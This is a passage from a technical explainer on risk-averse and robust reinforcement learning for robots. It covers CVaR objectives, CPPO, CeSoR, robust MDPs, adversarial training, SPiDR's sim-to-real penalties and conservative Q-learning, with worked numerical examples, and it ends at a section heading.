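A related measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is the return at the boundary of the tail. At 10%, policy A has a VaR of 100, because only half of its worst tenth of outcomes are crashes and the boundary falls among the successes. Its CVaR is −400. If each crash returned −9,000 instead of −900, the VaR would still be 100, but the CVaR would drop to −4,450. VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the boundary are, and Luo and Delage (2026) give this as their reason for not optimising a single VaR in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

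The fraction α sets the degree of caution. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. Policy A has the higher CVaR only if α is above 0.83.

A policy can still have a high CVaR if its disasters are much rarer than α. Suppose a third policy returns −900 once in 1,000 episodes and 100 otherwise. Its worst 5% contains one crash for every 49 successes, so its CVaR is 80, twice that of policy B. A developer who cannot accept one crash in 1,000 needs a much smaller α, or a direct limit on the probability of failure. A smaller α makes training harder because it leaves fewer episodes from which to estimate CVaR, and the worst 0.1% of 1,000 episodes is a single episode.

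Algorithms usually avoid sorting by means of an equivalent formula. With D for the return of an episode and (x)⁺ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

CVaR_α(D) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − D)⁺] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold η. For policy A at α = 10%, a threshold of 100 gives the correct value, 100 − 10 × 50 = −400, while thresholds of 0 and 200 give −450 and −1,300. The threshold that gives the highest value is always the VaR.

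### How CPPO trains against the tail

CPPO, the algorithm of Ying and colleagues, adds a CVaR constraint to PPO:

maximise J(π) subject to CVaR_α(D) ≥ β

The method uses a multiplier λ for the constraint and also learns the threshold η. Each round of training has five steps.

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record their returns.
2. Raise η if less than a fraction α of the returns lie below it, and lower it if more do. It therefore moves towards the boundary of the worst tail.
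3. Update the policy as in PPO, with an extra penalty of (λ/α)(η − D) for each episode whose return D is below η. Actions from those episodes become less probable.
4. Raise λ if the estimated tail average is below β, and lower it otherwise.
5. Reset β to the average return of the worst K episodes.

Suppose the worst fraction is 5%, η is currently 0 and λ is 0.1. A crash with a return of −900 then carries a penalty of 1,800 and counts as −2,700. Policy A's adjusted mean drops from 50 to −40, while policy B's stays at 40. B is the better choice for any λ above about 0.011.

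The last step updates the target β during training, because returns are low early on and a fixed β would be out of reach at first or too easy later. Ying and colleagues choose K so that K/N is larger than α. The worst K episodes then include some milder ones, so β is above the tail average of the same batch. In effect, the policy has to improve on its own recent worst returns. If it stops improving, the target remains out of reach and λ keeps rising, but if its returns fall, the target falls too. The final β therefore depends on the policy's returns during training, rather than on a safety limit chosen in advance. A developer who has such a limit needs to keep β fixed or check the final policy against the limit.

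Caution can lower average return, and Ying and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. If the best unconstrained policy has a mean return of J* and no episode can return more than M, the best constrained policy has a mean return of at least (J* − (1 − α)M)/α, where α is the tail fraction. With J* = 90, M = 100 and α = 5%, the guaranteed mean is only −100, so the bound is weak when the tail is small.

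The argument that CPPO is robust has a more serious gap. It starts from the value function range, the difference in value between the best and worst states. Ying and colleagues relax the worst state to the worst fraction of *starting* states, and prove that the CVaR of the returns is never higher than the CVaR of those states' values. Raising the tail of the returns therefore raises a lower bound on the value of bad starting states, but guarantees nothing about states that the policy never visits. Suppose a robot always starts in the middle of a platform, stays there and earns 90. It satisfies any tail constraint up to 90, however low the value of standing at the edge. On a more slippery floor it may slide to that edge, and meeting the constraint did not require it to learn how to recover.

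### What the CPPO experiments measured

Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method, each from a different random seed, on five simulated robots in MuJoCo. The table gives the average return in the undisturbed simulator, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Robot | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
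| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CPPO had a higher mean return than PPO on all five tasks, so the constraint did not reduce average performance here. Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising poor episodes also improves the average. The gap was larger than both standard deviations only on Swimmer, where a snake-like robot moves through fluid and cannot fall over. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot can fall, returns varied much less across CPPO's ten policies than across PPO's.

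The CPPO experiments simulated transition uncertainty by changing the body mass of every robot except Ant after training, and observation uncertainty by adding Gaussian noise to the sensor readings. CPPO generally kept the highest average return under both disturbances, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper.

These tests support the claim that CPPO policies get higher reward under moderate disturbance. They are weak evidence about catastrophes, because the results give average reward and not the number of falls. The results also omit the CVaR of the returns, which is the quantity the method constrains. Anyone who reproduces the experiment can measure both by recording, at each mass and noise level, the share of episodes that end in a fall and the average return of the worst 5% of episodes.

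### The link between CVaR and changed dynamics

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) connects CVaR to transition uncertainty. It proves that the CVaR of an episode's total cost equals the expected total cost when an adversary changes the transition probabilities within certain limits. At each step, the adversary may multiply the probability of each next state by some factor, provided the probabilities still add up to one. The product of these factors along any sequence of states may be at most 1/α.

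For the worst 5%, the budget is 20, so the adversary can raise policy A's chance of a crash from 5% to 100%. The expected return is then −900, which equals policy A's CVaR. For the policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes, the chance rises to 2%, and the expected return is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 80, which is also that policy's CVaR. A developer who optimises the tail average therefore also prepares for accidents being up to 20 times as likely.

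That budget covers the whole episode. An adversary that uses it all on one transition has nothing left, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,000 steps can raise a probability by only 0.3% at each step. Chow and colleagues consider this an advantage, because criteria that assume the worst case at every step are much more conservative. But this limit makes CVaR a poor model of a fixed mismatch between simulator and reality. If the real floor doubles the chance of a slip at every step, five slips in a row become 32 times as likely, which already exceeds the budget.

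The reweighting multiplies each event's probability, so it also cannot make an impossible event possible, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. If the simulated floor is never icy, the robot will not be prepared for ice at any value of α.

The same limit applies to CPPO's mass tests. MuJoCo's physics are deterministic, so a heavier robot reaches next states that had probability zero in training, and the theorem does not explain why CPPO did well with changed masses. In such a simulator, the worst tail contains unlucky starting positions and draws of the policy's random actions, and the adversary's budget covers only those. To include different masses or floors in the tail, a developer has to vary them during training.

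### Why the usual recursion fails for CVaR

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use some form of dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for the mean because a suitably weighted average of averages is the overall average. It does not work directly for CVaR, because the worst 5% of all episodes may include most of the episodes that pass through one state and none that pass through another.

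Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state. At each step, their programme divides the tail among the possible next states, gives each one its own risk level and picks the best action for that level. Several later methods relied on this programme. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the programme can miss the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels.

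Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and measures CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. In the first state, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always receives 10. If the agent takes the safe action, the worst half of outcomes are all 0. If it gambles, they are every −50 and some of the 10s, which average −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the programme returns 4.

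The error arises because the programme lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary divides the tail across the starting states. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the division. It would place all of the tail on the first state against the safe action, and 40% there against the gamble. In the programme, the adversary's best division puts 60% of the tail on the first state, which gives 4 with either action. Since both actions look equally good at that point, the programme could select the gamble.

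Godbout and Durand show that the programme's value is never below the true CVaR of the policy it returns, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also prove that in some problems no single policy of this kind is optimal at every initial risk level. They advise choosing the risk level first and then training a policy for it.

Another form of dynamic programming avoids the problem by adding the reward earned so far to the state. The developer fixes a threshold η and penalizes the agent at the end of the episode for any shortfall below it. For a fixed η, the objective is an ordinary expected cost, so the usual recursion applies, and an outer search finds the best threshold. Hau and colleagues confirm that their objection does not affect this approach, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to find an optimal deterministic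 policy by working backwards from the last step. The approach has practical drawbacks because the added variable is continuous and the agent gets feedback only at the end of the episode.

The approach also shows why past rewards matter. With a threshold of 50, an agent that has already earned 200 can risk losing 100 without any shortfall, while one that has earned 60 cannot. CPPO learns from the returns of whole episodes, so the faulty recursion does not affect it. But its policy depends only on the current state, and the best policy for CVaR may also depend on what the agent has already earned.

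### Training on failures alone

The simplest way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and update the policy on those alone. With α = 5%, this discards 95% of the data. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes a worse effect, "blindness to success". If the agent discovers a safe strategy, its successful episodes are not among the worst, so the algorithm never learns from them.

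They demonstrated this in a maze with a short route and a long route to a goal worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short route has the better mean return, but the long route has the better CVaR at 5%. During training with the standard method, the agent took the long route in up to half of a batch's episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent had reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst episodes, so they all had the same return of −32.

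Learning stops when all the returns in the tail are identical, because the standard method weights each episode in the tail by the difference between its return and the tail's boundary, which is then zero. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the chance of learning resuming falls exponentially as the share of episodes with the same worst return grows relative to the share in the tail. If the worst 25% of returns are identical, the tail is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance that learning resumes within a million updates is below one in ten million. An agent that crashes in a quarter of its early episodes, always for the same penalty, is in this position. CPPO is less exposed because its objective keeps the ordinary return, which includes the successful episodes.

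Their remedy, CeSoR, starts by optimizing the mean over all episodes and gradually narrows the tail to α over the first 80% of training, so the agent learns from successes first. It also samples dangerous conditions, such as an expensive guard, more often and reweights those episodes to correct for this. In the maze, gradually narrowing the tail alone led to the short route, and the extra sampling alone failed in the same way as the standard method. Only the combination learned the long route.

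CeSoR also did well in a driving simulation in which a car had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and the target was the worst 1% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average cost in that tail by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with ordinary training. The standard CVaR method did worse in that tail than training that ignored risk. But CeSoR needs control over the training conditions and a suitable description of them, so it fits simulators better than road data.

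Newer methods keep the successful episodes without that control. *Return Capping* (2025) lowers every return above a cap to the cap, so a success still counts as better than a failure but an exceptional success gets no extra credit. The right cap is the best policy's VaR, which developers rarely know in advance, and in some environments the results are sensitive to the minimum cap. Luo and Delage instead rely on CVaR being the average of all the VaRs within the tail. VaR does have a valid recursion, so their algorithm can learn from every step of every episode. It combines this signal with the standard CVaR update.

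The paper compares the methods on three tasks with ten random seeds each. In a maze, the standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping did not find the risk-averse route on every seed, even with the correct cap, while the paper's own algorithm settled on it quickly. In a lunar landing task, only the paper's algorithm came close to always choosing the safe side. The paper does not prove that the new update converges from an arbitrary starting point.

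In all three tasks, the risk came from random noise added to the reward, for example after a landing on the right-hand side. This makes risk-averse behaviour easy to recognise, but the noise only changes the reward, so the results don't show whether the method prevents crashes. Luo and Delage left out Ant and HalfCheetah, two of the robots in the CPPO tests, because it was unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like for them. Policies could earn high returns with these robots while wandering near the starting point.

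## Training for dynamics that differ from the simulator

A CVaR constraint covers only outcomes that can occur in the simulator. A developer who expects a different floor or a heavier load therefore has to choose several versions of the physics to train on, which form the uncertainty set. A set that is too narrow may not include the real robot's dynamics, but one that is too wide makes the policy give up performance to guard against conditions that never occur.

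### Setting the uncertainty set

A developer can measure a simulator's errors by comparing it with the real machine. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this with a racing drone called Swift. They first trained a policy in simulation, then flew it around the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. The errors in the simulated accelerations were similar in similar situations, so the team corrected each simulated acceleration by the average error at the five most similar recorded moments. The errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and speed varied more randomly, so the team fitted a probabilistic model to them and drew new error patterns from it during further training.

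Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from hitting the opponent. In simulated tests, three other controllers failed to complete a single lap once the dynamics or the observations changed, while Swift completed the track every time. The comparison favoured Swift because the simulated sensor errors came from the same fitted model it had trained on. The approach corrects the simulator for one drone on one track and leaves no deliberate margin for a damaged propeller or a different battery.

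Later racing drones did not need motion capture. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with a single camera that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and reached 100 km/h. This was the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international racing competition, according to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026).

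MonoRace relied on domain randomisation, or training in many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random. It varied drag, thrust, motor response and other parameters around their best estimates, in most cases by 40% or 50%. During the drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%, and the drone still flew stably.

Domain randomisation was one of the three methods that failed in the Swift tests. A likely reason is that the controllers trained on a simple flight model without the aerodynamic effects added in the tests, and varying a model's parameters cannot produce effects that its equations leave out. The MonoRace simulator, by contrast, already included the main aerodynamic forces.

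MonoRace's crashes showed the same limit. Its simulator predicted real lap times well but not crash rates, because it left out errors in the drone's vision. The policy that won the time trial crashed in two of seven flights, both times after hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its maximum reading. Varying drag and thrust in simulation, over any range, would not have reproduced that failure.

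A developer can set the ranges for physical quantities such as mass by weighing the robot with its lightest and heaviest loads and checking the manufacturer's tolerances for its motors. The range for an unknown probability can come from counts of how often the event happens. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method, which replaces each transition probability with a confidence interval. If a robot slips on 5 of 1,000 fast landings, the best estimate of the slip chance is 0.005, and a 95% interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0116. With 50 slips in 10,000 landings, the interval narrows to between 0.0037 and 0.0066.

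A guarantee for the whole model requires every interval to contain the true probability, so the method divides the permitted chance of error among the intervals. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and a 5% overall chance of error, the upper limit for 5 slips in 1,000 landings rises from 0.0116 to about 0.021. If the robot has never tried an action in some state, the interval for that action in that state runs from 0 to 1.

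### The robust Bellman update

In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to find the policy with the best return under the worst dynamics in a set. This problem is a robust MDP. The ordinary Bellman update sets the value of a state to the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the states that may follow. The robust version adds a minimum:

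V(s) = max over a of { min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′) V(s′) ] }

U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. For each action, the algorithm finds the distribution that gives the lowest value, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. It repeats the update for all states until the values stop changing.

Suppose that going fast gives a reward of 10 without a slip and −1,000 with one, while going slowly always gives 3. If the probability of a slip is p, the expected reward for going fast is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p. At p = 0.005 this is 4.95, so an ordinary planner goes fast. If p may be as high as 0.01, the worst-case expected reward is −0.1, so a robust planner goes slowly.

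Going fast is the better choice when the slip chance is below about 0.0069. The interval from 1,000 landings extends above that threshold, so the robust planner doesn't choose to go fast. With 10,000 landings, the whole interval is below the threshold and going fast is worth at least 3.3 at every slip chance in it, so the robust planner chooses it too. The estimated slip chance was 0.005 both times, so the robust planner's earlier choice was due to a lack of data.

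The update can treat each state and action by itself only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature, the imagined opponent, may choose the worst dynamics separately at each state and action. In reality, many transitions share a cause. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges in a steady wind of unknown direction. Wind from the left gives a slip chance of 0.01 on the first bridge and none on the second, and wind from the right does the opposite. If the robot carries on after any slip, going fast over both bridges is worth 9.9 in either wind, and going slowly is worth 6. A rectangular set allows the wind to blow from the left on the first bridge and from the right on the second. Going fast then appears to be worth −0.2, so the robot needlessly goes slowly.

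Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all such problems is unlikely to exist. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore keep only part of the shared structure. In one example, a Mars rover's chance of receiving a command depends on its position and on the unknown reliability of two satellite channels. Their method first finds the reliabilities that fit all the data together, then allows the choice among them to differ from state to state. The resulting set is never larger than the one from separate intervals and has the same confidence level. The method would not help on the bridges, because both wind directions would still fit the data.

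The method can also reveal a mistake in the model. If no pair of reliabilities fits all the intervals, the assumed relation between position and reception is probably wrong. Treating the intervals separately would miss this, because each can be satisfied on its own.

A robot with continuous states and a neural network policy has too many states and possible dynamics for an exact search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid this search when the set of possible dynamics has a particular shape. If the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of features, the worst-case estimate is the ordinary one plus a correction, equal to the size of the set times the length of the weight vector. The correction takes little computation, but it is the same in every state. It is therefore no larger at the edge of a platform, where the simulator may be inaccurate, than in the middle, where the simulator may be accurate.

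### Training against an adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the adversary, to look for the most harmful forces to apply to the simulated robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the policy fixed. The forces stand in for errors in the simulator, since unexpected friction or extra weight also acts on the robot as a force. The largest force the adversary may apply therefore determines the uncertainty set.

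Adversarial training can be unstable. Suppose the adversary can push from the left or the right, and the robot can brace fully against only one side at a time. When the adversary pushes from the left, the robot learns to brace against the left. The adversary then learns to push from the right, the robot follows, and the adversary switches back. A stance that handles both pushes fairly well would end the cycle, but it is never the best response to the adversary's current push. The quality of the final policy therefore depends on when training stops.

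If the adversary's forces are too strong early in training, the robot falls whatever it does and has no successful behaviour to learn from. A developer can start with small forces and raise the limit as the policy improves. Freezing the finished policy and training a new adversary against it also helps, because the new adversary may reveal weaknesses that the old one didn't exploit.

Domain randomisation draws the dynamics from a fixed distribution instead of letting an adversary choose them, so the training problem does not change as the policy improves. But it maximises the average return over the simulators, so it can favour a policy that does badly in some of them. For example, if half the simulated floors never cause a slip and the other half have a slip chance of 0.01, going fast earns 4.95 on average. That beats going slowly, even though going fast loses 0.1 on the worse floors.

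### Why a cost limit makes robustness harder

A robust constrained MDP has a worst case for the return and another for the cost. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, write the problem in this form:

maximise min over P in U of J_P(π), subject to max over P in U of C_P(π) ≤ d

J_P and C_P are the expected return and cost when the dynamics are P, and d is the cost budget. The dynamics that minimise the return may keep the cost within budget, so a policy trained only against those dynamics can still exceed the budget under others.

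For example, suppose a delivery robot earns a return of 60 on a rough floor, where it moves slowly and hits nothing. On a slippery floor it earns 100 but has a collision cost of 5, and the budget is 1. The worst floor for return is therefore not the worst floor for cost. If a single adversary chooses the floor to minimise the combined reward, return minus λ times cost, it compares 60 on the rough floor with 100 − 5λ on the slippery one, and chooses the rough floor whenever λ is below 8. The robot then trains only on the rough floor, where its cost is zero, and the multiplier rule lowers λ further because the cost is under the budget. The trained policy appears safe, but its cost on the slippery floor is five times the budget.

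Training therefore needs two worst-case estimates, one for the return and one for the cost. Even then, the usual multiplier may not find the best policy. In an ordinary constrained MDP, return and cost are both linear in how often each state-action pair occurs, which makes the problem convex. In the robust version, changing the policy can also change which dynamics are worst. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the problem is then no longer convex, which removes the usual justification for the multiplier. One alternative avoids the multiplier but requires a long search over possible returns, and errors in the value estimates can lead that search to a wrong result.

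Wan and colleagues try to avoid searching for the worst dynamics. Their method, Fuz-RL, adds several levels of random noise to the state, estimates the future return and cost at each level, and combines the estimates using learned weights that emphasise low returns and high costs. They prove that this solves the robust constrained problem if the weights cover the worst dynamics for both return and cost. But Fuz-RL learns the weights from training episodes, which does not guarantee that they meet this condition.

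### How SPiDR adds uncertainty to the cost

*SPiDR* (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization; As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps domain randomisation and penalises the policy for entering situations where the simulators' predictions differ.

Their starting point is that domain randomisation tends to underestimate the real cost. When there is a cost limit, domain randomisation requires only that the average cost across all simulators stay within the budget. If nine simulated floors have no cost and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is 0.8, which meets a budget of 1. A robot whose real floor resembles the tenth will incur about eight times the budget.

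The underestimate can also occur when all the simulators are close to reality. As and colleagues construct an example in which the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. The table shows the chance of reaching the costly state in one version of the example.

| | In every simulator | In reality |
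|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Action 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The budget allows a chance of 0.51. Training chooses action 1 because it gives more reward and just meets the budget in every simulator. In the real environment, action 1 exceeds the budget, and only action 2 is safe.

As and colleagues then prove a bound on the underestimate:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · D

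D is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states along the policy's path, and L is the maximum rate at which the expected future cost changes between neighbouring states. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance is small when the displacement is small. If the discount is 0.99, the mismatch is one millimetre per step, and the future cost rises by at most 5 per metre towards an edge, the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most 99 × 5 × 0.001, or about 0.5.

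If training adds at least this much to the simulated cost and the total still meets the budget, the real cost must meet it too. This is SPiDR's safety guarantee. But neither D nor L is known without real data, so in practice SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

To calculate v, the algorithm gives the same state and action to n simulators with different parameters. It takes the variance of their predictions for each component of the next state and adds up the variances. If half the simulators predict a foot position of 10 cm and half predict 14 cm, that component contributes 4 cm². If they all predict 10 cm, it contributes nothing.

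1. Draw a batch of simulators with random parameters, and an ensemble of n further simulators for each one.
2. In each simulator of the batch, let the policy choose an action, and record the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. Give the same state and action to the n ensemble members and calculate v from their predictions.
4. Add λ · v to the recorded cost, and continue from the next state of the batch simulator.
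5. Train the policy on these episodes with any algorithm for constrained MDPs.

The ensemble is needed only during training, so the robot runs just the policy. In three simulated walking and running tasks, an ensemble of eight simulators was enough to keep the safety cost within its limit, and even 32 added little to the training time.

As and colleagues also examined which states and actions are penalized in a task where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and the cart applied a large force. A small error there can decide which way the pole falls, so the penalty discourages abrupt actions when they are most dangerous.

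### What the robot trials showed

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained five policies per method in simulation, then ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. Domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real car. SPiDR stayed within the limit and also did better at the task. The policy trained with domain randomisation often overshot the goal because it drove faster and relied on braking and steering that the real car could not match. SPiDR avoided this by driving more slowly.

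The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint went past 75% of its limit, because large joint movements can make the legs collide. Domain randomisation again met the cost limit only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the real robot. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot, so SPiDR did not lower its cost by keeping the robot still. Replacing the underlying learning algorithm with PPO gave the same result.

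As and colleagues also tested RAMU on the Go1. RAMU is a robust method by Queeney and Benosman that applies risk measures to the value estimates. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in 12% of the trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. This is weak evidence about the two ways of handling uncertainty, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. They suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

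The joint-angle cost is a warning sign of damage, and the difference in that cost between SPiDR and domain randomisation does not measure how many falls SPiDR prevented. The absence of falls is encouraging, but a robot that falls in one run out of twenty still has about an 8% chance of not falling in 50 runs.

The choice of λ also used information from the real robots. As and colleagues first measured the typical size of v in simulation and chose λ so that the penalty was about as large as the ordinary cost. They then started with a high value on the real robot and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. If the starting value is high enough, even the first run is safe, and later runs only recover performance. But the developer has to judge what is high enough before seeing any real data. On the car, they tried values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and with 45 the car stayed within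 the budget and still reached the goal.

Two simpler remedies failed on the car. In simulation, policies trained with domain randomisation still broke the cost limit after As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. For the real car, they also trained with a smaller budget than the one that applied in use. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, and with a budget of 0, the training algorithm never found a policy that met that budget, even in simulation. A smaller budget requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

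### When all the simulators make the same mistake

SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mismatch is bounded by an expression that includes the disagreement between simulators. The bound has other terms, including one that depends on how far reality lies from the mixture of simulators and does not shrink as the ensemble grows. The penalty λ · v can cover that term only if v never comes close to zero. The proof therefore assumes a minimum disagreement at every state and action, and the required λ grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero.

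The assumption fails when all the simulators omit the same effect. Suppose 100 simulators vary the robot's mass, its motor strength and the friction of the floor, but none includes loose tiles. They may make very similar predictions of where the robot's foot will be after it steps on a tile, so the penalty there is close to zero even though the real tile slides. Adding 100 more simulators of the same kind doesn't help, and increasing λ has little effect because it multiplies a number close to zero. SPiDR's ensemble members differ only in the parameters the developer chose to vary, so the similarity of their predictions is no evidence about anything else.

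The example with two actions shows a subtler version of the problem. All its simulators are identical, so v measures only the randomness of the outcome. If the two possible next states are one unit apart, v is 0.2499 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, so the penalty is nearly the same for both and merely tightens the budget. With a discount of 0.99, only λ = 3.96 gives the safe policy. A smaller value leaves some probability of taking action 1, and with a larger one, no policy meets the budget. The example has no slack in its budget. A range of values would probably work in a real task, but the simulators could not be used to find it.

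The proof also fits deterministic simulators poorly. It assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is finite between each simulator and the mixture of all of them. A deterministic simulator predicts a single next state. If the parameters vary continuously and change that state, the mixture gives any single state a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. Most of the simulated tests used MuJoCo, which is deterministic, so SPiDR's success in those tests does not follow from this part of the theory.

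In one of these experiments, a simulated version of the race-car task, the training simulators all ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method to stay within the cost limit. This is probably because the training simulators already disagreed more during fast driving and hard steering, when tyres also slip, so the penalty slowed the car in the right places. The penalty would not give the same protection if the simulators all omitted a hazard in conditions where their predictions agreed, such as a loose tile in an otherwise predictable floor.

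On six simulated tasks, As and colleagues also compared the total penalty with the gap between the cost in training and the cost in the test simulator. The penalty was larger than the gap on all six, but the margin was close to zero on the task with a walking humanoid. This comparison requires the real cost, so a developer cannot make it for a real robot before the robot has run.

Short runs under safe conditions can partly check whether the simulators cover the robot's real dynamics. For each recorded step, the developer can start all the simulators from the recorded state, apply the recorded action and see whether the real next state lies within the spread of their predictions. If real outcomes repeatedly fall outside the spread by more than the sensor error, either the parameter ranges are too narrow or the simulators lack an effect. If widening the ranges does not help, the developer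 has to find the missing effect and add it to the simulators. The check covers only the states that the robot visits during these runs, so it can miss, for example, the effect of a loose tile that the robot has not yet stepped on.

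## Penalising predictions the data does not support

A simulator may leave out the loose tile, but recordings from the real robot include every effect the robot encountered. A developer can train a policy on those recordings, or on a dynamics model fitted to them. The recordings cover only some of the possible actions, but the learning algorithm estimates values for the rest too. If it greatly overestimates the value of an untried action, the policy learns to take that action.

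### How taking the maximum selects errors

Suppose a robot near an edge has one move left before the episode ends, so the value of each move is just its reward. The recordings contain 500 slow steps and none of the faster moves, all of which would end in a fall.

| Move | Recorded examples | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow step | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Long step | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Hop | 0 | 0 | −3 |
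| Leap | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The errors for the three untried moves add up to zero, so the estimates are not too high on average. But the policy takes the move with the highest estimate, the leap, and the robot falls. The algorithm also gives the robot's current position a value of 12, although no move there earns more than 10.

The bias grows with the number of actions compared. If the actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

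The error then spreads to earlier states. The usual update is Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's choice in the next state, so most of the false 12 passes to the state before the edge. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) report that the estimated values commonly keep growing during training while real performance collapses. An agent that learns by trial would eventually leap, fall and correct its estimate, but one that learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, cannot do so before the robot is in use.

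### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and the recordings lack. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) adapted its training objective in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. In the original version, the critic minimises

α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

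where y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) is the usual target. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Take a batch of recorded steps and calculate y for each.
2. In the same states, draw actions from the current policy.
3. Adjust the critic to fit y, while pushing down the values of the policy's actions and pushing up the values of the recorded ones. The weight α sets the strength of the push.
4. Update the policy towards the actions that now have the highest values.

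If the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the size of the correction:

Q(s, a) = y − α · (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

Here β(a | s) is the share of recorded actions in state s that were a. Suppose the recorded robot leapt 5% of the time and stepped slowly 95% of the time, the new policy does each half the time, and α is 2. The value of leaping drops by 18, and the value of a slow step rises by 0.95. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the value drops by about 8.5. The correction never raises this average, so apart from sampling error in y, the critic underestimates the policy's value.

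For an action with no recorded examples, β is zero and the stored value would fall without limit. A neural network's estimate falls less, because the same parameters determine the values of similar recorded actions. The actual margin therefore depends on how the network generalises.

The correction lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data, whether or not they are dangerous. A harmless sidestep loses as much value as an equally rare but dangerous leap, which is a form of conservatism. If the data come from a reckless driver, dangerous manoeuvres are common, and only the recorded crashes lower their estimated value.

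### Subtracting model uncertainty from the reward

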